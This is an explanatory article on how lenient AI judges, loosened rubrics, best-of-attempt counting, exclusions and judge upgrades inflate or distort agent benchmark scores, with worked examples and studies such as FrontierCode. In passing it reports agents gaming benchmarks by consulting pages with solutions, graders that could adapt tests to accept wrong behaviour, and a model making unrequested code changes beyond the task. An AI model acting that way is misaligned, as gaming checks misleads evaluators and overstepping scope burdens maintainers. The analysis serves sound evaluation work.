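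Suppose the support team has 100 test attempts and a calibration set of 50 good and 50 bad ones. With the lenient judge, the corrected score has a standard error of about 9 points. If people labelled the 100 test attempts instead, the labelling effort would be the same, but the standard error would be about 5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with all seven AI judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Labelling the test directly gave a more precise result than correcting the judge. Even with unlimited test attempts, a judge that errs equally often in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time before correction can be more precise than direct labelling. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for correction to be more precise.

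Labeling more bad attempts than good ones helps a little, because most of the uncertainty about a lenient judge comes from its false positive rate. For the judge in the example, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives about three bad attempts for every good one.

The correction is most attractive when a team can reuse one calibration set for many agents, but reuse works only if the judge's error rates are the same for each agent. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and warn that differences in length or style could break it. The length-biased judge, with a TPR of 98%, shows how. In March, half the agent's bad replies are long and the judge's FPR is 30%, so an agent with a true success rate of 40% scores 57.2%. In April, all its replies are long and the FPR is 50%, so the same agent scores 69.2% without getting better. Correcting both scores with March's error rates gives 40% for March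 and 57.6% for April, which increases the false gain from 12 points to 17.6.

A judge's errors can also reverse the ranking of real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen.

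One alternative is to label a sample of each agent's own attempts, work out how far the judge's pass rate differs from the human one, and adjust that agent's score by the difference. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version of this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the share of good work in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test. The support team therefore can't rely on March's labels to correct April's score by this method either, and needs some labels from April.

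### Why AI judges give too much credit

Judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's account of what it did. In tests by Sun and colleagues, two-thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task as complete. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions and left only the screenshots, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that a failed run is likely to pass if it ends with a confident claim of success. That is plausible, but the drop in accuracy shows that the text is also useful evidence, so removing all of it doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

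The problem was worst on a set of 284 difficult runs, many of which had divided the human labellers. About 70% of these runs were failures, and the best judge was no more accurate than one that marked every run as a failure. GPT-4o passed 83% of the failed runs.

Answers that sound informative can also mislead judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that choose between two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that 32% share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

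The evidence on length is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026, not the 2024 paper of the same name) separated length from quality by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama favoured the padded versions by 0.44, Gemini Pro by 0.40 and Gemini Flash by 0.24, while Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). All four judges chose complete answers over cut-off ones at least 88% of the time, so even the three that favoured padding could recognise quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that wordiness swayed judges of image-based answers more than answer order did.

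In contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. It used one rubric and one way of measuring length, and warns against assuming the bias has disappeared elsewhere. These studies also asked judges to choose between two answers, so they show what sways a judge but not how many extra bad attempts it would pass when grading one attempt at a time.

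A judge without a reference answer has less to check the work against. This may help explain the very high FPRs on the programming comments, since a faulty program can have many valid comments. By contrast, the verifier for the agent benchmark Gaia2 compares each run with a solution prepared by people. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier passed were good, and it passed 95% of the good ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the Gaia2 verifier uses programmed checks instead of an AI judge.

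A judge may also favour an agent that learned from the judge's own model or a close relative. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own "student", the copy trained on its answers, exceeds the average of two judges' rates for that student. If the student's teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's rate is 20% above that.

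For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge was the model that had written their training answers, 8.9% when it was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when it came from another series by the same company. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so it is common but not universal. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' work, and rewriting the answers in a different style roughly halved the score for one pair, which suggests that the judges were responding to familiar style and formatting. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. If it carries over to pass-or-fail grading, the judge will be more lenient towards some agents than others, and applying the same correction to every agent will fail.

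### Agreement with experts, and judges that are too strict

Teams often check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for *PHMForge*, a benchmark on industrial maintenance. Experts rated 30 of its tasks for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated the same tasks with the same rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 between the experts across the three criteria. Agreement between the judge and the experts' consensus was 0.61.

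The judge in that study rated test questions rather than an agent's work, so the figure is little direct evidence about leniency. The results for separate criteria are more informative. The judge rated realism too high (alpha 0.55) and the suitability of the difficulty too low (0.58), but came closer to the experts on correctness (0.71). A judge can therefore be generous on one criterion and harsh on another, which a single agreement figure won't show.

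Agreement also varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* reports kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, on a set of hard comparisons called JudgeBench. Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 for three Anthropic models and averaged 0.47 for three OpenAI models.

Two judges can also be about equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 83.3% of runs and the strictest judge on 83.9%. The strictest judge passed only 7.8% of the bad runs but also failed 27% of the good ones. For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the strictest judge would report about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 54%.

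Other studies have found overly strict judges. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. *SLMJury* (2026) examined small models as judges and found that 35–40% of the errors made by the best three were rejections of correct answers. Some of the rejected answers were mathematical solutions in unusual notation.

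In *UDHRBench* (2026), judges looked for human-rights violations in AI models' answers. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-language model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the imbalance for both Fanar and ChatGPT. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false alarms fell from at least 14:1 to about 5:1. A team can therefore make a judge more or less lenient by changing its prompt, without replacing the model.

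## Looser rubrics applied to unchanged work

A team can also raise its score without changing the agent or the judge, by changing what the judge has to look for. Rubric loosening is any rubric change that turns failures into passes, or raises scores, on unchanged run records. Changing how the team combines verdicts or which tasks it counts can have the same effect. The table lists seven common changes.

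| Operation | What the team does | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Demoting a blocker | Lets an attempt pass without a criterion that used to fail it outright | Rubric |
| Lowering a threshold | Lets an attempt pass with fewer criteria met, or with a lower total | Rubric |
| Accepting looser matches | Gives credit for work that only resembles what a criterion required | Rubric |
| Reweighting | Shifts weight towards criteria that the agent usually meets | Rubric |
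| Adding partial credit | Counts an attempt as a fraction instead of a pass or a fail | Combining rule |
| Counting the best of several attempts | Credits a task if any attempt at it passed | Combining rule |
| Dropping failed tasks | Removes tasks that the agent failed, on the grounds that they are invalid | Task list |

The categories overlap a little. For example, a pass threshold usually appears in the rubric but takes effect only when someone combines the verdicts. In practice, whether anyone has to review the work again matters more than the category. Accepting looser matches changes the verdicts on individual criteria, so the judge has to reread the run records. A team that has stored its verdicts for each criterion can calculate the effect of the other six operations in a spreadsheet, though counting the best of several attempts requires several attempts at each task.

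### A worked example with 100 stored runs

Suppose the support team has stored 100 runs of refund tasks and grades them on three criteria: whether the agent refunded the correct amount, verified the customer's identity and sent an explanation.

| Runs | Correct refund | Identity verified | Explanation sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
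| 15 | No | No | No |

The score depends on the grading rule:

| Grading rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria required | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| All three required, 15 total failures dropped | 40 / 85 | 47% |
| Explanation optional | (40 + 25) / 100 | 65% |
| Equal partial credit | (40 × 3 + 25 × 2 + 20 × 2) / 300 | 70% |
| Explanation optional, 15 total failures dropped | 65 / 85 | 76.5% |
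| Any two criteria required | (40 + 25 + 20) / 100 | 85% |
| Any two required, 15 total failures dropped | 85 / 85 | 100% |

The agent issued the same refunds and sent the same messages in every row. It did everything right in only 40 of 100 runs, yet it can get a perfect score after two changes to the grading.

The operations also reinforce one another. Dropping the 15 failures adds 7 points when all three criteria are required, but 11.5 points once the explanation is optional. Removing 15% of the runs, all of them failures, multiplies any score by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so a higher score gains more points.

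With partial credit, the 20 runs that skipped the identity check each score two-thirds of a point, the same as the 25 runs that only lacked an explanation, even though the agent may have paid a stranger when it skipped the check.

Under partial credit, the score is a weighted average of how often the agent meets each criterion: 85% for the refund, 65% for identity and 60% for the explanation. Equal weights give 70%. Changing the weights to 60%, 20% and 20% raises the score to 76%. Reweighting can't raise it above 85%, the rate for the easiest criterion.

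The table omits the effect of looser matching because that effect depends on what the agent wrote. Suppose the team rewords the third criterion to accept any message after the refund, and 10 of the 25 runs without an explanation contain a message such as "All done!" Those 10 now meet all three criteria, and the strict score rises from 40% to 50%.

Suppose the 100 runs are two attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the rubric counts only the better attempt. If the 40 full successes fall on 20 tasks, two on each, 40% of tasks have at least one full success, but if they fall on 40 different tasks, 80% do. In both cases, 40% of attempts fully succeed.

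Some of these changes could be justified, since overly strict tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports this problem in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. But even a justified change raises scores without any improvement in the work being graded.

### Thresholds, attempts and exclusions in published tests

Lowering the pass threshold raises scores more when more attempts narrowly missed the old one. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, agents answer technical questions about real codebases. The 124 questions average about 12 criteria each, and each criterion is a factual claim that a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and the top models scored about 30%.

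An agent that meets each of 12 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all 12 on 28% of questions. Allowing one miss would more than double its score, to 66%, and allowing two would raise it to 89%. Real criteria aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a codebase tends to miss several facts together, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

In July 2026, Scale Labs also raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500. This changed the harness, but answers are still graded against the same rubric.

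The rule for combining attempts can change a published score by about 10 points. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* describes 103 tasks in building and repairing data pipelines, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5, in Snowflake's harness, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts but on all three attempts for 64.1% of tasks. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 40%. It is much higher because the agent tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

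Those two figures also limit what a best-of-three score could be. Opus 5 succeeded on all three attempts for 64.1% of tasks. Its other successes must come from tasks with one or two successes each, so it succeeded at least once on between 79% and 93% of tasks. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was also 64.1%. Comparing that average with Opus 5's all-three figure would suggest a tie, although the two agents are almost 10 points apart when scored by the same rule. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced that another coding benchmark would measure both the any-of-three rate and the all-three rate, which at least lets readers see which rule each score uses.

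Exclusions matter most when they depend on the agent's own result. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. Anthropic left 34 of the 200 tasks out of its results because the original program scored below 0.9 on their hidden tests. A team can apply that rule without knowing how any agent did.

Timeouts are different because they happen during the agent's attempt. In a chemistry test, Anthropic excluded 10 of Opus 5's 1,260 attempts because they timed out, and reported a score of 61.6%. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 61.1%. Anthropic disclosed the exclusion and said it could change the score by no more than 0.6 points, so it hardly matters here. But if an agent timed out on 15% of its attempts, the same policy would raise its score as much as removing the 15 failures raises the support agent's.

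### Softer style criteria, unchanged facts

A total score can also rise while the factual criteria and their results stay the same. Suppose the support team gives 60% of the score to facts (both a correct refund and a verified identity) and 40% to style (a warm tone and a short reply). The facts are right in 65% of runs and the style is acceptable in 50%, so the score is 0.60 × 65 + 0.40 × 50 = 59%. The team then decides that its style rules were too strict and loosens them until 80% of the same replies pass on style. The score rises to 71%, while the factual pass rate is still 65%.

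Effort criteria work the same way. If the team stops deducting points for taking more than ten turns, runs that exceed ten turns score higher even though customers' refunds are no better.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, combines strict requirements with softer ones. It aims to judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's patch (its proposed code change). Version 1.0, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), has 150 tasks from open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. All 150 tasks form the Extended set, the 100 hardest form the Main set, and the 50 hardest form the Diamond set.

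The criteria cover more than whether the code works. Tests check its behaviour, and commands check that it builds and follows the project's formatting rules. Scope criteria limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the fault.

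Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. FrontierCode therefore has both a pass rate and a score. If the support team adopted this system, made the refund and identity check blockers, and weighted all criteria equally, its pass rate would be 65%. Its score would be 56.7%, because 25 of the passing runs would earn only two-thirds credit.

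In one of the published tasks, the agent has to create a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the helper and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, only the first line of each warning will go to the new destination. The maintainer therefore made it a blocker to use the helper for the whole message. Demoting that blocker would raise the score of an otherwise acceptable patch from zero to most of the available credit without any change to the code.

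FrontierCode also uses a deliberate form of looser matching. A fixed test can fail a good patch because a function has an unexpected name, so an AI model adjusts the tests or the surrounding code to fit the patch before the grader runs the tests. This works only if the model changes nothing but superficial details. If it also adapted a test to accept wrong behaviour, a patch that should fail would pass.

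Lu and colleagues describe several checks on each rubric. The task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looks for further tricks. The author also writes a valid solution unlike the reference one to test whether the rubric is too rigid, then calibrates the scale with four distinct solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher check the result, and most tasks go back for revision more than once.

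These checks are unusually thorough, but they use only a few solutions per task. Four solutions that scored 0, 30, 60 and 100 would stay in the right order even if an edit raised the middle two to 50 and 80. A rubric edit can also pass standard validation and still change verdicts in only one domain, such as security fixes.

### Where FrontierCode's strictness lies

Anthropic published both the score and the pass rate for three models on the Main set of version 1.0. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average credit per passing patch.

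| Model | Score | Pass rate | Average credit per passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% | 48.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 37.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 90% |

Patches that cleared the blockers got nearly full marks. If Cognition had awarded full credit on every non-blocking criterion, their scores would have risen by only about 3 points, and the pass rates would not have changed. Softer style items could therefore not inflate scores in this benchmark by more than that. The blockers affect scores far more, because between 51% and 72% of the patches failed them and scored zero.

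Some of those blockers concern restraint rather than correctness, and they can lower a capable model's score a lot. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5 got its best Main score, 53.4%, at medium reasoning effort and did worse at the highest settings. Anthropic attributes the decline to unrequested improvements, which the grader penalises even when they are good. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* relays an example from the FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee. Opus 5 fixed a problem by changing one character on its lowest setting, but on a much higher setting it also refactored 34 lines of surrounding code.

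Two changes could recover the points lost at high effort. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks, though it published the scores without that instruction. The instruction would give a maintainer smaller patches to read. Cognition could instead relax the scope criterion, which would raise the scores of the existing sprawling patches without reducing what the maintainer has to read.

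Cognition's reporting rule is also slightly generous, since it lists each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5 on the Diamond set, that gave 6.3%, whereas Anthropic reported 5.7% at the xhigh setting it used for every model. Choosing the best setting raises scores for the same reason as counting the best of several attempts.

### From version 1.0 to 1.1

Version 1.1 kept the same numbers of tasks, 100 in Main and 150 in Extended. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised grader gives zero to runs flagged for consulting pages that contain the solution, which it distinguishes from ordinary internet use. In *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast episode on agents that game benchmarks, Wilson (2026) describes Cognition's post about 1.1 as covering "revision and rubric changes" but doesn't specify the criteria.

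Two models have scores on both versions:

| Model and task set | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Main | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Extended | 51.8% | 59.6% | +7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, Main | 46.3% | 53.5% | +7.2 |

The internet rule can't explain these increases, because giving zero to flagged runs can only lower a score. Chance is also unlikely to explain Opus 4.8's increase. Each Main score averages five attempts at 100 tasks, and if the tasks are the same, two such averages would rarely differ by more than about 6 points by chance. The choice of reasoning setting doesn't explain Opus 4.8's increase either, since both of its Main scores are its best across settings. The setting may account for part of Fable 5's increase, because its 1.0 score is from xhigh and its 1.1 score is from whichever setting did best.

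That leaves the rubric changes, new runs in a different harness, or both to explain the rise. Opus 4.8's Main and Extended scores imply an average of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks under version 1.0 and about 86% under 1.1, so almost the whole rise came from the 100 hardest. These figures are approximate because its best setting may differ between the two sets. The pattern fits equally well with the old rubric being too strict on hard tasks or the new one being too lenient on them. To find out which, someone would have to regrade the stored 1.0 patches with the 1.1 rubric and read the ones whose verdicts changed.

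Comparing scores across versions can overstate progress. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on version 1.0, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 53.4% on version 1.1, a difference of 19.1 points. On version 1.1 alone, the gain is 6.9 points, and the other 12.2 come from the change of version. Anthropic avoided this problem by using version 1.1 for both models when it announced Opus 5.

### From version 1.1 to 2.0

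Scores went the other way in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
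| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and Cognition says it raised the standard for an acceptable patch, so the change may look like the reverse of rubric loosening. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the prompt mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both.

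But the tasks also changed. They come from 55% more repositories and include more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. These agents wrote new patches for new problems, so the comparison doesn't hold the work constant.

A stricter rubric and harder work can lower scores by almost the same amount, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which one caused a drop. Suppose each task has 7 blockers and an agent clears each one 92% of the time, independently. It passes 56% of tasks. Adding 3 blockers of the same difficulty, an increase of 43%, reduces the pass rate to 43%. If the number of blockers stays at 7 but the tasks get harder, so that the agent clears each one only 88.8% of the time, it passes 43.5% of tasks. Either change would be large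 enough to account for Opus 5.5's drop of 9.1 points.

The ranking also doesn't show whether scores fell because of stricter grading or harder tasks. SWE-2 was third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, and it lost almost three times as many points as Opus 5.5. Perhaps it tends to fix only the bug it was told about, so the thoroughness criteria would lower its score sharply. It might equally be weaker on large changes or on the kinds of project that Cognition added. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, which Cognition presents as a clearer separation between tiers of capability, but either stricter blockers or harder tasks could have widened it.

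To isolate the rubric's effect, Cognition would have to grade one set of patches under both standards. Most of FrontierCode's criteria are specific to a task, so it couldn't just apply the 2.0 rubric to the stored 1.1 patches. Maintainers would need to write the extra blockers that the new standard calls for on the old tasks, then regrade the old patches with and without them.

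## What happens when the judge is replaced

Teams often replace an AI judge just because a newer model has come out. They keep the rubric, the prompt and the pass mark, so the change can look like routine maintenance. The support team did this between March and April. Studies that had older and newer judges grade identical work found that newer judges aren't always stricter, contrary to what many people assume. The team therefore can't treat its 16-point rise as a cautious estimate of the agent's improvement. The studies also found changes that an average score doesn't reveal.

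### What can change inside a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with a short formula:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is the judge's reading of the work on each criterion, and w is the weight it gives each reading. The judge multiplies each reading by its weight and adds the results. The offset b shifts every total by the same amount, and g converts the total to the scale the team sees. A new version of the judge can have a different w, b or g.

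Suppose the old judge scores four of the support agent's replies, weighting accuracy at 70% and tone at 30%. The last three columns show the scores from three possible replacements: one adds a point to every score, one swaps the two weights, and one squeezes the scale so much that every score rounds to 7.

| Reply | Accuracy | Tone | Old judge | Offset raised | Weights swapped | Scale squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
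| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Average | | | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 7 |
| Pass rate (mark of 5.5) | | | 50% | 75% | 25% | 100% |

The new judge scores every reply one point higher, so the replies stay in the same order. The team can recalibrate by subtracting a point from each new score or by raising the pass mark to 6.5.

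Swapping the weights changes the ranking. Reply A falls from first place to third and the pass rate halves, but the average score stays the same. Recalibrating the old scores can't fix this, because two replies with the same old score can get different new ones. For example, the old judge would give 6.9 both to a reply with 9 for accuracy and 2 for tone and to a reply with 6 for accuracy and 9 for tone. The new judge would give them 4.1 and 8.1. The team has to regrade the old replies with the new judge or keep the old judge.

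This judge compresses the scale so much that every reply passes, and the scores can no longer be used to tell which reply is better. Recalibration cannot recover that difference, so the team should not use this judge.

### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested real judge upgrades on 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of the submissions and identified their weaknesses. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and analysis for each stage before collecting any of that stage's verdicts. They used three pairs of open models and froze the exact files, so only the model changed within a pair.

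Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, a constructed set of 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The other 300 formed a wider pool. The table shows the change in average score in standard deviations (SD), how far apart each judge placed the sound and flawed anchors, and, in the last column, how much of the pool's top 30% changed.

| Upgrade | Change on anchors | Change on wider pool | Gap between sound and flawed | Top 30% replaced |
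|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, unclear | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's change was mainly a constant shift in scores. A conversion fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed about three-quarters or more of the difference in averages. But even a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Recalibration would therefore correct a monthly average much better than it would correct the score of any one attempt.

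Gemma's pool average barely changed, which is misleading because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled. The new version scored the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 SD lower than the old version did, and it scored the highest-rated third 0.43 SD higher. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59) than those of the other five models (0.29 to 0.35). The new Gemma was probably a better judge than the old one, but the two versions' scores were not comparable.

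The new version of Mistral was worse at distinguishing between proposals. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so 86% of all pairs were tied. It was still reading the proposals, since it wrote specific comments on each one before giving the usual score. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do, so the fault lay in how it turned its assessment into a score.

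That fault depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in the new Mistral's scores, though the spread remained at least 42% below the old version's. The same rewording hardly affected the old version. On 48 code-review tasks, the new Mistral was much more lenient than the old one but could still tell clean code from faulty code. A team therefore can't rely on someone else's check of a judge if that check used different work.

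Some of the turnover in the top 30% comes from the judges' own inconsistency. Zhang and Yang had each model grade the pool again and estimated that the upgrade added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. When the old Mistral graded the pool twice, 38% of its top group changed. The 59% figure is also much weaker evidence of the collapse than the 93% figure, because when most proposals are tied, the top 30% depends heavily on how the researchers break ties.

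### Whether the new judge simply knew more

A newer judge might apply the same standard with better information. The new Qwen model, for example, recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one. If knowledge explained the difference in the judges' scores, giving both the same facts should make those scores converge.

Zhang and Yang tested the Qwen and Gemma pairs on 128 proposals, giving the old and new judges in each pair the same short sheet of neutral facts about each proposal. A model from another family wrote the sheets. The gap between the old and new judges shrank by only 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

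The researchers also tried placebo sheets of true but useless statements, such as a general definition of reinforcement learning. These narrowed the gap by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma, at least as much as the real facts did. The small effect of the fact sheets therefore seems to come from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text contains.

This result is limited because the fact sheets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, leaving out most of what determines a proposal's soundness. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects based on the reviewers' findings, which covered 29% of the weaknesses. The lists seemed to help the Qwen pair, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral did not show the effect. Evidence written by experts might still bring two judges closer together.

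New versions of a judge also seem to interpret the work differently, which the formula leaves out because it treats z as fixed. An AI model compared the old and new judges' comments on proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. It found that the comments had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked this model against human readers, so the percentages are rough.

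### A 200-call check before switching

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls, in which the old and new judges grade the same anchors several times. The team then asks the following questions in order and acts on the first warning sign it finds.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Don't use the new judge |
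| Has the order changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge agrees with itself | Grade the old work again, or keep the old judge |
| Has the zero point shifted? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the audit on two more pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model. Both new judges still separated sound from flawed proposals, and the judges in each pair disagreed on more than 10% of decisions, so the audit's recommendation in both cases was to recalibrate.

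The researchers then had the GPT pair grade 220 more proposals. The two models disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions, compared with 12.5% on the anchors, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. The anchors had shown the right direction but greatly underestimated the size of the change, while for Gemma they had overestimated it. A small constructed set can show that a judge has changed without giving a good estimate of how much a team's own scores will move.

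These two trials also didn't test whether the rankings stayed the same, because the researchers had set thresholds in advance only for lost resolution and disagreement at the pass mark. The GPT pair would fail the table's standard, since the two versions agreed at 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while each agreed with itself at 0.89 or more. All three open pairs fail too, including Qwen, which the paper classes as mainly a shifted zero point. Under the rule as written, a team would regrade its old work after almost every upgrade. That may be a sensible precaution, but it makes the distinction between the two repairs less useful in practice.

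The choice of anchors also matters. About 24 were enough for judges that still worked, if the set included both sound and flawed examples. Of the random draws of eight anchors, 62% lacked the mix needed to compare the two groups. The support team would need examples of both good and bad refund attempts, already known to be so, because it could learn little about a customer service judge from research proposals.

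### Are newer judges stricter?

The Qwen result alone refutes the claim that newer judges are always stricter. But the three upgrades can't show that newer judges are usually more lenient, or how often a collapse like Mistral's occurs, because they are a small, non-random sample of the upgrades teams make.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), two Gemini models scored chat answers and summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

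| Upgrade | Work graded | Newer judge on average | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Research proposals | 0.33 SD more lenient | Zhang and Yang |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Research proposals | Unclear | Zhang and Yang |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Research proposals | More lenient, but collapsed | Zhang and Yang |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Research proposals | 0.73 SD stricter | Zhang and Yang |
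| DeepSeek flash to pro | Research proposals | 0.42 SD more lenient | Zhang and Yang |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | 45 points more lenient | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | 133 points stricter | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | 19 points stricter | Sunkavalli |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points more lenient | Sunkavalli |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | Essays | 71 points stricter | Sunkavalli |
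| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash | Chat answers and summaries | Up to 0.07 more lenient | Li |

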